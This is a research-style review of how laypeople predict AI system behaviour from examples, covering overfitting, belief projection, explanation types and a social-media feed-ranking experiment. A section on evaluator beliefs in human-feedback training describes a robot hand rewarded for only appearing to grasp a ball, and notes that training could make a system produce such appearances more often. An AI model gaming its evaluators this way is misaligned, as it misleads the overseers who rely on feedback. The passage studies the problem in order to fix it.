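# How people overfit when predicting AI behaviour, and how to design explanations for laypeople

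## What it means to predict an AI system from examples

People who use an artificial intelligence (AI) system, or are affected by its decisions, mostly know it from its behaviour. They see what it did in some cases and form expectations about what it will do in others. Researchers in explainable AI, the field that builds tools to help people understand such systems, have tested how accurate these expectations are and what improves them.

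Predicting an AI system from examples is difficult. Suppose a person watches a bank's loan-screening system decide six applications, then tries to predict its decision on the seventh.

| Applicant | Age | Yearly income | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44 | $58,000 | approved |
| 2 | 31 | $33,000 | refused |
| 3 | 52 | $71,000 | approved |
| 4 | 26 | $24,000 | refused |
| 5 | 61 | $64,000 | approved |
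| 6 | 38 | $41,000 | refused |
| 7 | 29 | $75,000 | ? |

In the first six cases, the system approved everyone over 40 and refused everyone younger. The person therefore expects it to refuse applicant 7, who is 29, but it approves her. The system approves anyone who earns more than $50,000, whatever their age. This income rule fitted the first six cases as well as the age rule did, so the person could not have worked out from those cases which rule the system used.

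The belief that the system approves people over 40 is a mental model, meaning a belief about how a system behaves that a person uses to predict what it will do. Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026), in *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, point out that a mental model need not describe how the system works internally. People can work a refrigerator's controls without knowing its thermodynamics. But a mental model must let them answer what-if questions. Koujalgi, Anderson and colleagues (2025), in *How to Measure Human-AI Prediction Accuracy in Explainable AI Systems*, describe people as "executing" such models in their heads, including for situations they haven't encountered yet.

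Age here is a surface pattern, an easily noticed feature that goes along with the system's behaviour in the cases seen but does not drive it. The person who relied on it has overfitted. Engineers say a program overfits when it fits the quirks of its training data and then does badly on anything else. A person overfits by adopting a rule that fits the cases seen because of chance or local patterns, and that predicts new cases worse. People find such patterns easily, since an application form has many details and some will line up with any handful of decisions. If the link with age was a coincidence, the rule will soon fail. If older applicants at this branch really do earn more, the rule may work there for months and fail only when a different sort of applicant turns up.

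People can also predict wrongly without drawing on the cases at all. Someone might expect the system to approve applicant 2 because he would lend to her himself. This is belief projection, which means expecting the system to judge as you would. He hasn't overfitted to the six decisions, because he drew no rule from them, so showing him better-chosen decisions may not help.

### Tests of prediction

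In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) proposed two tests that researchers still use. In forward simulation, a person sees a new input and predicts the system's output, such as whether it will approve applicant 7. In counterfactual simulation, the person starts from a case with a known outcome and predicts how a change to the input would affect the output. For example, the system approved applicant 1, who is 44 and earns $58,000, and the person predicts whether it would still approve her if she were 30. Someone who thinks the system decides by age will answer no, but the system would approve her. Changing one detail at a time separates the effect of age from that of income, which the original six cases could not do.

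Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed the test but did not run it. They suggested asking people to find a change that would flip the decision. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, made the changes themselves and asked people only to predict the new output, because this is easier to do at scale. Participants in either test may give their own opinion instead of a prediction. To guard against this, Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, told people to predict what a "robot" would answer, regardless of their own beliefs.

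Simulatability is how well people can predict a system's outputs, and researchers usually measure it with and without an explanation. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) subtracts accuracy without the explanation from accuracy with it. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) divides accuracy with the explanation by accuracy without it. If people predict 60 of 100 new loan decisions correctly without an explanation and 72 with one, subtraction gives a gain of 12 percentage points and division gives a ratio of 1.2. Both methods count a prediction as correct when it matches what the system did, even if the system decided badly.

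Small design choices can spoil a test. An explanation of a decision often reveals the decision, so Hase and Bansal tested people on different cases from those they had explained, and Colin and colleagues removed the explanations before testing. Hase and Bansal also balanced cases the system got right with cases it got wrong. Otherwise, a participant who simply knew the right answers would seem to understand the system.

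Even a careful test can make the age rule look better than it is if the new applicants come from the same branch as the old ones. A transfer test uses cases drawn in a different way from the ones the person learned from. For the loan system, these might include young engineers on high salaries and pensioners on small incomes. Someone who had learned the income rule would predict these cases as well as before, while someone who had learned the age rule would do badly.

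Marking predictions as right or wrong works poorly when a system has many possible outputs. Koujalgi and colleagues asked 86 people to predict four moves by a program playing a board game with 36 squares. Ten people got the first move right, three the second, three the third and 80 the fourth. When nearly everyone is wrong or nearly everyone is right, an explanation has little room to make a visible difference. Koujalgi and colleagues propose partial credit, based on how highly the program rated the move the person guessed. Partial credit would also suit a lender's system that sets interest rates, where a guess of 7 per cent is much better than 15 if the true figure is 7.2.

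Who takes the test also matters. In this field, a layperson is someone with no training in machine learning, like the participants in most online studies. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommended laypeople partly because they are cheaper and easier to recruit than experts. Hase and Bansal instead used 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics, because the explanations being tested involved probabilities. Explanations that helped those students might not help people without that background, such as some loan applicants.

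### Prediction, trust and the feeling of understanding

Prediction can be used to measure understanding because someone who has grasped the rule behind a system's decisions can apply it to cases they have not seen. Someone who cannot do this has not learned the rule from the explanation, however much they liked it. Colin and colleagues add that psychologists have long held that explanations serve to support learning and generalisation. But a person can predict well for the wrong reason, as someone using the age rule could at a branch where older people earn more. Counterfactual and transfer tests are meant to catch this.

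In *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022) distinguish three things a person might know about a system. For the loan system, these are whether an applicant will repay, whether the system will approve the applicant, and whether the system's decision is a mistake. Prediction measures the second. In the 32 papers they reviewed, every quantitative measure of behaviour concerned one of the three.

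Chen and colleagues also argue that knowing what a system will do does not by itself help anyone catch its errors. A person might know that the system approves loans for everyone who earns more than $50,000 and have no idea which of those people will default. To spot a bad decision, they also need some knowledge of lending. Chen and colleagues show formally that an explanation built from the system's own behaviour can improve understanding of that behaviour, but cannot improve judgements about the right answer unless one assumes something about the intuitions people bring to the explanation.

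Trusting a system or agreeing with it is different from being able to predict it. A loan officer who accepts all of a system's decisions may still be unable to predict any of them. An increase in agreement also doesn't show that people have become better at judging whether the system is right. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026), people judged a language model's answers to hard exam problems. When they were also shown the model's arguments for its answers, they accepted more of the correct answers and slightly more of the wrong ones.

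The feeling of understanding is the easiest thing to measure, because it only takes a questionnaire. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), for example, reports that explanations raised it. But psychologists have long known that this feeling is unreliable. People think they understand how a complicated thing works until somebody asks them to explain it, which psychologists call the illusion of explanatory depth. *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, 2021) looked for this illusion in a setting close to the loan case. The researchers asked 40 people in a supervised study, and another 107 online, to act as private lenders. Participants saw 16 loan requests, each with a predicted risk of default and shading that showed how much each detail had contributed to the prediction. Their sense of understanding fell after the researchers tested them on it.

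In *Perceived System Predictability*, Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026) had 200 people study a program that labels sentences as positive or negative in mood, predict its labels for new sentences, and rate how predictable they found it. The correlation between their ratings and their accuracy was 0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero. People who saw the importance of each word as a coloured heatmap found the program more predictable than people who saw the same information as a bar chart, but they did not predict it any better. Adding randomness to the program made participants' predictions worse but did not make them feel any less able to predict it.

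After adjusting for trust and other factors, Schuff and colleagues found that people who felt more able to predict the program were moderately better at it, while people who trusted it more were worse. Nobody noticed the added randomness, and the researchers suspect this was because participants mistook their own view of each sentence's mood for knowledge of the program. If so, belief projection can produce confidence as well as errors.

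An explanation can also be accurate and still fail to help. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) separates faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation describes what the system does, from plausibility, which is how convincing people find it. "The system prefers applicants with settled lives" would sound plausible to someone who had just watched it approve three older people, but it would be false. A printout of every number inside the system would be entirely faithful, but Colin and colleagues note that no user could take it in. Readers can also misread a faithful explanation, a problem that *Explanation Navigator* (2026) treats as separate from failing to understand the system. All of these failures produce wrong answers on a prediction test, so the test alone does not show which one occurred.

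### Predicting a system and deciding with its help

The most serious objection to prediction tests comes from *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020). A proxy task is a simplified exercise that stands in for the real use of a system, and predicting the system's output is a common one. Buçinca and colleagues tested two kinds of explanation in a prediction task and in a real decision task with nearly the same materials, to see whether the results would agree.

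Both experiments used 24 photographs of plates of food and a simulated AI that judged whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients. The AI was right 75 per cent of the time. Its explanations either showed four other plates it treated as similar or listed the main ingredients it had recognised. Each participant who received explanations saw both kinds, one in each half of the session.

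In the prediction task, 183 people saw each plate with its true fat content and an explanation, and predicted what the AI would decide. They were right 64 per cent of the time with either kind of explanation, but 62 per cent would rather have used the AI whose explanations showed example plates, and 58 per cent trusted that AI more.

In the decision task, 102 other people judged the fat content for themselves. Those without help from the AI were right 46 per cent of the time, compared with 68 per cent for those given recommendations alone and 74 per cent for those also given explanations. The preference was reversed in this task, with 63 per cent favouring the AI that listed ingredients and 65 per cent trusting it more. But when the AI's recommendation was wrong, people reached the correct answer only 48 per cent of the time with ingredient lists, compared with 63 per cent with example plates.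 Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

The researchers attribute the difference to mental effort. A prediction task forces people to study the explanation, and they then prefer whichever kind is easier to use. People making a real decision can skip the explanation and accept the recommendation, and the researchers suspect that they did so when the ingredient lists looked like hard work. A further study fits this account. Eleven people did the decision task while thinking aloud, which presumably made them pay attention, and eight preferred the example plates, as people had in the prediction task.

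The finding is a good reason not to choose an explanation for a loan officer based on a prediction test, but it is weaker evidence against prediction tests in general. Preference and trust reversed between the experiments. Accuracy did not differ between the explanations in the prediction task, but it did in the decision task when the AI was wrong. The prediction task was also an easy test of learning, because the screen showed both the explanation and the truth for each plate. Anyone who simply gave the truth as their prediction would have scored 75 per cent, well above the average participant. Buçinca and colleagues did not test whether people had learned a rule they could apply to new plates without help.

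The objection also depends on who is predicting. Chen and colleagues observe that a loan officer mainly wants to know who will repay, whereas an applicant may care more about what the system will do and where it goes wrong. For an applicant deciding whether to apply, or to wait until after a pay rise, predicting the system is the real task. Popowski and colleagues make a similar case for social media users and the wider public, who need to know how an algorithm will treat them before they can decide how to deal with it.

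### Four kinds of explanation

Researchers have tried to improve people's predictions with four kinds of explanation, each of which the loan system could offer:

- A feature attribution scores how much each part of the input contributed to the output: income counted for a great deal, age for nothing.
- Chosen examples are cases picked to teach the rule, such as two applicants of the same age with different incomes and opposite decisions.
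- A concept-based explanation uses ideas people already name, such as "ability to repay".
- A language model can explain itself in its own words, by giving reasons for its answer or by writing out steps on the way to it.

Two questions remain. The first is whether people who predict AI systems from examples overfit, or mostly make other errors, such as belief projection. The second is whether translating an explanation into familiar concepts corrects the error. Being told that the system uses "ability to repay" might lead the person watching those six decisions to base their predictions on income rather than age. But it might also leave them to decide for themselves what sort of person repays a loan, and to keep predicting from that.

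## Theories of how people generalise from a system's behaviour

The age rule in the loan example fitted all six decisions, even though the system did not use age. Such a fit can easily happen by chance, as simple arithmetic shows.

### How often chance produces a perfect rule

Suppose the application form has 20 yes/no details that have nothing to do with the decision, such as whether the applicant owns a car or applied on a Monday. Treat each detail as an independent toss of a fair coin. The chance that car ownership matches all n decisions, with a yes for every approval and a no for every refusal, is 1 in 2^n. A detail that exactly reverses the decisions would look just as useful ("it refuses car owners"), which doubles the chance to 2^(1−n). The chance that one detail does neither is 1 − 2^(1−n), and the chance that all k details do neither is that number multiplied by itself k times.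 So the probability that at least one irrelevant detail fits perfectly is

1 − (1 − 2^(1−n))^k

For 20 details and six decisions, this comes to about 47 per cent. After 12 decisions it is about 1 per cent.

| Decisions seen | 20 irrelevant details | 100 irrelevant details |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 99.7% | almost 100% |
| 6 | 47% | 96% |
| 9 | 8% | 32% |
| 12 | 1% | 5% |

A rule that arises this way is useless for the next applicant, since it will be right half the time.

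A rule based on a number such as age is more likely to fit by chance than one based on a yes/no detail, because the person also chooses the cut-off. If the system approved three applicants out of six, an unrelated number has a one in ten chance of separating the approved from the refused at some cut-off, compared with one in 32 for a yes/no detail. Combining details adds many more possible rules. Twenty yes/no details make 190 pairs, and someone might consider rules such as "it approves people whose answers to these two questions match". On average, 0.6 single-detail rules would fit six decisions by chance. Including the pairs raises the average to between six and seven.

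The calculation counts all the available rules, including many that people would dismiss, such as a bank approving loans by the day of the week. It also assumes that the details are independent. People can quickly rule out a coincidental detail by seeing more decisions, but not a detail that is correlated with income.

### Simple rules and complex rules

Someone who considers only simple rules is less likely to be fooled by coincidences, but may miss a rule that really is complicated. Statisticians call this the bias-variance trade-off. A learner with high bias expects the world to be simple and underfits, missing real regularities, while one with high variance also adapts to accidents in the cases it sees and overfits. As rules become more complex, accuracy on new cases first rises and then falls. The best level of complexity depends on how much of what the learner sees is regular and how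 much is noise.

*Conceptual Complexity and the Bias-Variance Tradeoff* (Briscoe and Feldman, 2006) uses this idea to compare two established theories of how people learn categories. In prototype theories, people average the members of a category and compare new cases with the average. In exemplar theories, they remember individual members and compare new cases with all of them. An average is too simple to describe a category that has two separate clusters, whereas a memory of every member can describe any category.

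To see where people fall between these extremes, Briscoe and Feldman asked 13 undergraduates to sort ships into pirates and "good guys" by their flags. Each flag showed a rectangle of varying width and a sword at a varying angle. The target category's flags clustered around one combination of width and angle at the easiest of five levels, and around five combinations at the hardest. The students sorted 150 ships at each level and learned after every answer whether they were right. Their accuracy fell steadily as the number of clusters rose, from about 80 per cent with two clusters to near chance with four or more. A prototype model did worse than the students on categories with two or three clusters, while an exemplar model did better than them on the most complex categories.

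Briscoe and Feldman conclude that people fall somewhere in the middle. They describe the exemplar model as overfitting relative to people, but some categories really were complex, and the model classified those correctly more often than the students, who underfit them. People may similarly underfit an AI system's behaviour if its rule is complicated enough. Compactness is one of the three conditions that Popowski and colleagues set for a predictable algorithm, along with availability and alignment.

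People can make the opposite error, choosing too complex a rule, when they pick from ready-made options. In Johnson, Jin and Keil's *Simplicity and Goodness-of-Fit in Explanation* (2014), 75 people recruited online looked at 16 scatterplots of two invented properties of minerals. For each plot, they picked one of four curves, from a straight line (degree 1) to a line with several bends (degree 4). By standard statistical criteria, the best choice was degree 2 for half the plots and degree 3 for the other half, an average of 2.5. People chose curves with an average degree of 2.72. It made no difference whether they were asked which curve best represented the data or which would best predict a new sample.

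The bias was small and came from the plots where degree 2 was best. On the other plots, people chose slightly too simple a curve. Johnson and colleagues then altered the points so that the more complex curves no longer fitted better, and the average degree chosen by a new group fell to 2.12. People therefore respond to fit, but they also misjudge it. When another group rated how closely each curve followed the altered points, they gave the straight lines the lowest ratings, although these fitted best.

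Johnson and colleagues contrast their result with an earlier experiment by Little and Shiffrin, in which people who drew their own curves made them too simple. The difference could matter for explanations of AI systems, because someone who works out a rule alone may settle for one that is too simple, while someone offered several may prefer the most elaborate.

A simple rule often predicts better than a complex one. *Homo Heuristicus* (Gigerenzer and Brighton, 2009) reviews a comparison of three strategies on 20 sets of real data, with questions such as which of two Chicago high schools has the higher dropout rate. Multiple regression, a standard statistical method, gives every clue its own weight. Tallying counts the clues for and against, weighting them equally. Take-the-best uses the most reliable clue that distinguishes the two schools and ignores the rest. Regression fitted the known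 data best but predicted new data worst. Take-the-best predicted new data most accurately, using an average of 2.4 clues while the others used 7.7. The comparison tested strategies on data, so it shows what would work for people but not what people do.

Tallying tends to beat regression when the outcome is hard to predict, the clues overlap and there are no more than about ten cases per clue. The person watching the loan system has six cases and 20 or more clues, so a simple rule is a sensible choice. Bear and Cushman add in *Loss Functions Modulate the Optimal Bias-Variance Trade-off* (2020) that simpler models are also preferable when large errors are especially harmful.

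A preference for simplicity reduces the number of rules a person tries, but it doesn't help them choose between age and income in the loan example, because those two rules are equally simple and fit equally well. The take-the-best heuristic doesn't give them a good way to choose either.

### Explaining past the exceptions

People who watch a system usually try to explain what it does, and doing so changes what they learn. *The Hazards of Explanation* (Williams, Lombrozo and Rehder, 2013) starts from a view in the philosophy of science that a good explanation shows how an event fits a broad pattern. If this view is right, trying to explain something should lead people to look for broad patterns, even unreliable ones.

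In their first experiment, 240 people learned to sort ten imaginary vehicles into two categories, "Dax" and "Kez". Each vehicle had a unique colour, a feature suited to a cold or a warm climate (one "drives on glaciers", another "drives in jungles") and three irrelevant features. For half the participants, climate predicted the category every time. For the rest, it predicted the wrong category for two of the ten vehicles. Anyone could get a perfect score by memorising the colours. After each answer, some participants explained aloud why the vehicle might belong to its category, while others said whatever they were thinking. They continued until they had sorted all ten correctly or completed 15 rounds.

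When the climate pattern had exceptions, 52 per cent of the people who explained never had a perfect round, compared with 25 per cent of those who thought aloud. When the pattern was reliable, the explainers learned slightly faster, but the difference could have been chance. In later tests, the explainers knew more than the other group about the climate features but less about the colours, because explaining had moved their attention from the individual vehicles to the pattern.

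The second experiment was closer to predicting an AI system, because participants had to predict behaviour. They learned to predict which of ten people often gave to charity, using each person's photograph, name, age, personality trait and two irrelevant facts. Age and personality each predicted giving, either perfectly or with two exceptions. This time the comparison group knew they would have to explain the behaviour later, so both groups had the same reason to think an explanation existed. Explaining made no difference when the patterns were perfect, but increased errors when they had exceptions. The explainers did especially badly on the exceptions from the second round to the fifth and last, although they saw the right answer every time. In a similar experiment by the same researchers (Williams, Lombrozo and Rehder, *Explaining drives the discovery of real and illusory patterns*, 2011),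 the harm shrank over four rounds.

These learners underfitted, meaning that their rule was too simple for the cases they saw. Advice to prefer simpler rules would have made them do worse. But people who overlook exceptions are also much more likely to find accidental patterns. With ten decisions and 20 irrelevant details, the chance that at least one detail fits the decisions perfectly is about 4 per cent. If the person accepts a rule with up to two exceptions, the chance rises to about 90 per cent. Overlooking exceptions can therefore lead someone to apply a real pattern too widely or to adopt a spurious one.

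Williams and colleagues point out that ignoring exceptions can be wise when observations are noisy. This applies less to a loan system that always gives the same answer to the same form, because each exception then reflects something in its rule. The experiments also concern explanations that people produce themselves, and reading an explanation that comes with an AI system's decision may not have the same effect.

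### Belief projection

The theories so far concern rules that people draw from cases. Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022), in *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, begin with what people believe before they see any cases. They argue that people assume an AI system will judge as they do, just as they assume this of a stranger. People then compare any explanation they receive with the one they would have given.

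The theory deals with saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most influenced a system's label for it. Imagine a photograph that the system has labelled either "toaster" or "quill". A person predicts the label as follows:

1. She starts from her own view of the photograph. She thinks it shows a toaster, so she gives a 70 per cent chance that the system said "toaster" and 30 per cent that it said "quill". This is her prior.
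2. She imagines which parts she would highlight to justify "toaster", and which to justify "quill".
3. She compares the system's map with each of these imagined maps. The theory scores the overlap from 0 (none) to 1 (identical).
4. She treats a close match as evidence for that label. Here Yang and colleagues borrow a law from the psychologist Roger Shepard, who found that people's readiness to generalise from one thing to another falls roughly exponentially as the two become less similar. Each label gets a weight of e^(−λ(1 − overlap)), where λ sets how steep the fall is.
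5. She combines the prior with the weights by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on evidence:

P(label given map) = prior × weight, divided by the sum of prior × weight over both labels

Suppose the map overlaps 0.2 with her toaster map and 0.8 with her quill map, and λ is 4. The weights are then 0.04 for "toaster" and 0.45 for "quill". Multiplying these by the priors gives 0.029 and 0.135, so she now thinks there is an 83 per cent chance that the system said "quill". If the map had overlapped equally with both, the weights would have been equal and she would have kept her original view. On this theory, a faithful explanation can leave a person's view unchanged because it highlights what she would have highlighted for either answer.

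Yang and colleagues tested the theory on 89 photographs and an image classifier that had labelled 30 of them correctly and 59 wrongly. Participants guessed which of two labels the classifier had given each photograph, one of which was always correct. Forty-one participants saw only the photographs, and 46 also saw saliency maps. The researchers made the maps with Bayesian Teaching, a method that selects evidence by its likely effect on a learner. To estimate the maps people would have in mind, they asked 137 others to draw around the regions that mattered for one label or the other.

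| | Classifier right | Classifier wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions without maps | 86% | 33% |
| Correct predictions with maps | 83% | 47% |

Without maps, people expected the classifier to give the true label 73 per cent of the time, so they usually failed to predict its mistakes. The maps helped people predict these mistakes, but they still got slightly fewer than half right. For 33 of the 89 photographs, the maps made people's predictions less accurate.

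The theory's predictions of how accurate people would be on each photograph had a rank correlation of 0.86 with their actual accuracy. Some of that fit comes from the prior, which the researchers took from the answers of the group without maps, but the full theory fitted significantly better than the prior alone. It also fitted better than versions with a less natural measure of similarity or without Shepard's steady decline, which supports the idea that people compare the system's explanation with their own. Similarity may also shape what people expect of a system on other tasks after watching it on one. Researchers call this relation the human generalization function.

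The evidence for projection itself is less direct. People found the photographs easy to classify, so their own judgement was nearly always correct. Someone who expected the classifier to be accurate, without thinking it resembled them, would have given the same answers. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need cases that people get wrong or disagree about.

### Evaluators who misread what a system did

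Wrong beliefs about a system do further damage when the people who hold them help to train it. Many developers train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge a system's behaviour and training makes the behaviour they favour more likely. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes an early case in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. Evaluators watching on video sometimes thought the hand was holding the ball when it was only in front of it, and rewarded the hand.

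Lang and Forré express the problem in algebra. They describe each piece of behaviour by its features, and suppose that the evaluator places a fixed value on each feature. Two sums then matter:

True worth = the sum, over all features, of (amount present × value)

Feedback = the sum, over all features, of (amount the evaluator believes is present × value)

The sums differ whenever the evaluator misperceives a feature she cares about. One of Lang and Forré's examples concerns an evaluator who rates four samples of computer code. She believes that they have these features:

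| Sample | Security flaw | Syntax error | Simplicity | Validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Sample D contains a security flaw that she missed. If she values validity at 3 and a security flaw at −5, she rates D at 3, although it is really worth −2 to her. Her four ratings also contain no information about how much she dislikes security flaws. The security-flaw column holds only zeros, so she would have given the same ratings if she had valued a flaw at +5. A training process that tries to work out her values from her ratings could conclude that she likes insecure code.

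Lang and Forré use the term ambiguity for what the feedback leaves open in this way. They prove that it disappears if the evaluator's beliefs about the samples are varied enough that every combination of features that can really occur is a weighted sum of combinations she believed she saw. In the example, one more sample is enough. Suppose sample E is valid code with a flaw that she notices, and she rates it −2. She believes E differs from D, which she rated 3, only by the flaw, so she must value a flaw at −5.

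This works even though she is still wrong about D, but only if the developers know what she believed. If they described D by its actual features, D and E would be identical samples with different ratings, and the feedback would make no sense. Lang and Forré propose modelling what evaluators believe, so that developers can match each rating to the behaviour the evaluator thought she saw. The proposal is theoretical, and its main difficulty is finding out what people believe. Lang and Forré suggest that future experiments use large AI models to approximate the features people think in.

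The robot-hand evaluators relied on how the grasp looked on the screen, where a hand in front of a ball looks like a hand holding one. Unlike an observer's bad prediction, an evaluator's reward can change the system, making it produce this appearance more often without grasping the ball. The appearance then becomes an even worse guide to whether the hand is holding the ball.

### Telling the errors apart

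These accounts predict different mistakes. To tell them apart, a researcher needs to have people predict the system's behaviour on cases they have seen, on new cases from the same source and on a transfer test. The researcher also needs to ask people how they would decide each case themselves, ideally before they see what the system did.

| Error | Cases already seen | New cases | Pattern in the mistakes |
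|---|---|---|---|
| Overfitting | Good | Worse, especially in a transfer test | They follow a detail that happened to fit earlier |
| Belief projection | Poor where the person disagrees with the system | Poor where the person disagrees with the system | They match the person's own judgement |
| Too broad a rule | Poor on the exceptions | Poor on similar exceptions | They follow the main pattern |

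Someone who has learned the age rule gets all six original loan decisions right and makes mistakes only on later applicants. Someone who projects his own judgement onto the system may also be wrong about the original six, for instance by insisting that it would lend to applicant 2. His accuracy depends on how often he agrees with the system. Someone whose rule is too broad also makes mistakes on the original cases, but only on those that break the pattern.

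In the charity experiment by Williams and colleagues, the explainers' extra errors fell mainly on the exceptions, which suggests that they applied too broad a rule. The results of Yang and colleagues look like projection, but a general expectation of accuracy would produce the same figures. The evidence for overfitting is weaker. People in the study by Johnson and colleagues chose curves that were slightly too complex, but they did not predict new points, and the study did not involve an AI system. Calculations of chance patterns show that people have ample opportunity to overfit, but not how often they do so.

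The errors can also occur together, because people's opinions influence which patterns they notice. Someone who thinks that older people are safer borrowers will probably notice the link with age before the link with income. Her mistakes will then match both her own judgement and an accidental pattern in the cases. A researcher could find out which she is relying on by asking her about an applicant for whom the two lead to different predictions, such as a 55-year-old who has just gone bankrupt. She is using the age rule if she predicts approval, and projecting if she predicts refusal because she would refuse him herself.

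## Experiments in which people see only examples

Researchers can find out what rules people draw from a system's behaviour by showing them examples without explanation and asking for predictions. Popowski and colleagues did this with 1,250 people, who each studied a social media feed and tried to work out how an algorithm had ordered it. The researchers registered their hypothesis and analysis in advance, so they could not adjust either to suit the results.

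### Which algorithms people should be able to predict

Popowski and colleagues argue that a complex algorithm can be easier to predict than a simple one. Most people can predict how a large language model will sort posts into political and non-political because they know what politics is, even though the model may have hundreds of billions of parameters. A program that counts first-person pronouns is easy to write, but few people reading a feed would think of pronouns.

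Their theory starts from the steps by which people form a mental model. A person has to notice what the system responds to, hold it in mind as a single idea and apply that idea to new cases. Each step depends on a property of the algorithm. Its concept must be available, meaning that it comes to mind easily in that setting. It must be compact, so that people can treat it as one idea. And it must be aligned, meaning that people who apply the concept get the same answers as the algorithm. (The word has nothing to do here with whether an AI system shares human values.)

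| Criterion | Ranking that meets it | Ranking that fails it |
|---|---|---|
| Available | Most likes, a number shown on every post | Most commas as a share of punctuation |
| Compact | Most toxic, a single familiar idea | Likes minus twenty times retweets, divided by views |
| Aligned | Most recent, which anyone can check from the date | Most caring, as judged by a program that often gets political posts wrong |

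The rankings in the middle column meet all three criteria, while each ranking on the right fails only the one in its row. According to the theory, people can predict an algorithm if and only if it meets all three. Whether an algorithm meets them depends partly on the audience. For example, a birdwatcher may be able to predict a program that distinguishes crows from ravens when almost no one else can.

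### The feed experiment

Popowski and colleagues built 25 ranking algorithms, with at least two for every combination of criteria met and failed, and assigned about 50 people to each. The posts came from the home feeds of many Twitter users, and the researchers kept only those about politics. Each post showed its text, date, likes, views, replies and retweets. Participants then went through three phases:

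1. **Exposure.** They saw six posts that the algorithm had ranked very high and six that it had ranked very low, and could add more, eight at a time. They had to study the feed for at least a minute.
2. **Practice.** They saw ten pairs of new posts, predicted which post in each pair the algorithm would rank higher, and learned after each answer whether they were right. They could look back at the original feed.
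3. **Test.** They did the same for 30 more pairs without feedback, and earned a small bonus for each correct answer beyond the 15 that guessing would give on average.

Afterwards, they described in their own words how they thought the algorithm worked.

People predicted correctly 85 per cent of the time when the algorithm met all three criteria and 54 per cent of the time when it did not. Average accuracy was at least 79.6 per cent for each of the five algorithms that met all three, and at most 61.6 per cent for each of the other 20. People could predict the toxicity ranking, which used a deep learning model, but did little better than chance with the simple comma count.

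The researchers also checked whether the criteria helped singly or in pairs. Only the three-way interaction was statistically significant. Meeting all three criteria multiplied the odds of a correct prediction by about six, beyond any effects the criteria had singly or in pairs.

Two of the researchers compared each participant's description with the real algorithm. People whose mental model matched it completely were right 97.5 per cent of the time, compared with 90 per cent for those with a strong but incomplete match and an average of 55 per cent for those whose model was completely wrong. People therefore had little trouble applying the right rule once they found it, but only 133 of the 1,250 had a strong or complete match. Of these, 125 had an algorithm that met all three criteria.

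The theory is less well supported for borderline cases, because the researchers decided which algorithms met which criteria. In an earlier version of the study, people did well on a ranking by likes divided by views, which the researchers had classed as not compact. Being both available and aligned also helped on its own in that version, contrary to the theory. Popowski and colleagues traced the problem to that ranking, then dropped it and two others that were hard to classify before running the larger study. This was a reasonable way to get a clean test, but it doesn't show how many features people can combine before an algorithm stops being predictable.

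Alignment also comes close to assuming what the theory is meant to explain. If people who apply a concept get the same answers as the algorithm, they can predict the algorithm once they have thought of the concept. And when an algorithm fails this criterion, some of the errors are unavoidable. The researchers made some rankings unaligned by swapping posts at random, so even someone who knew that the algorithm ranked by likes would have been wrong about the swapped posts. Popowski and colleagues suggest measuring the criteria independently, for example by asking people to list the algorithms they can think of, or to rank posts by the concept themselves.

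### Where the wrong rules came from

Most participants adopted a wrong rule, and some of their errors look like overfitting. But the evidence is mixed.

When engagement (likes, views, replies and retweets) played no part in the ranking, 44 per cent of people still said it did. Nineteen per cent wrongly named the posting time and 17 per cent the political leaning of the posts. Popowski and colleagues attribute this to availability, since people expect a social media algorithm to use these features. Someone who names likes for this reason is relying on a prior expectation, not overfitting to the posts. This isn't quite belief projection either, because they may not think likes are a good way to rank posts.

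The researchers may also have prompted these answers by telling people, before they saw the feed, that engagement and posting time could affect the order. Some of those who named engagement may have noticed a real pattern. In the feed that put the newest posts first, for instance, ranking by likes would have given the right answer for 70 per cent of pairs. The 44 per cent therefore includes answers based on expectation, suggestion and observation, and only those based on observation could involve overfitting.

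Better evidence of overfitting is that more than 50 participants said they had added features to their rule after making mistakes in practice. One began with posting time, added engagement after getting a few answers wrong, and then wondered whether political content mattered too. Someone who adds a feature after every mistake can end up with a rule that fits all the practice questions but has little to do with the algorithm.

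With only ten practice questions, an irrelevant feature can easily seem to work. It has a 17 per cent chance of giving the right answer on at least seven of the ten. With five independent irrelevant features, the chance that at least one does so is 61 per cent. Participants regularly relied on wrong rules that were about 70 per cent accurate, so people seem willing to accept a rule that works this often.

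Even so, the results don't show that patching did any harm. Among people whose rule was completely wrong, accuracy was about 55 per cent however many features they named. If extra features had led people to overfit, those who named more should have done worse. Most lists were short anyway. About half of participants named only one feature, both overall and among those who were wrong.

Many of the longer lists weren't rules. One participant, for example, thought that the ranking had "something to do with" views, retweets, the date and whether the post mentioned Trump or Biden, but did not say how these combined. Almost any ranking would fit such a belief, so practice could not disprove it, but it was no use for choosing between two posts. People with wrong rules also often said that they were unsure, so some may have been guessing because they had found no pattern, rather than believing in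 a false one.

The researchers tested people only on new pairs, so they couldn't identify overfitting. That would have required comparing predictions about posts people had already seen with predictions about new ones. Some people with the wrong rule did very well on the new pairs.

### Why a test from the same pool rewards surface patterns

One woman predicted how an algorithm would rank posts by putting the shorter post first. She was right 87 per cent of the time, although the algorithm used likes, retweets and views, not length. Two people whose algorithm counted first-person pronouns were nearly perfect in both practice and test using a rule that ranked posts "15, 16, or 17 days old lower".

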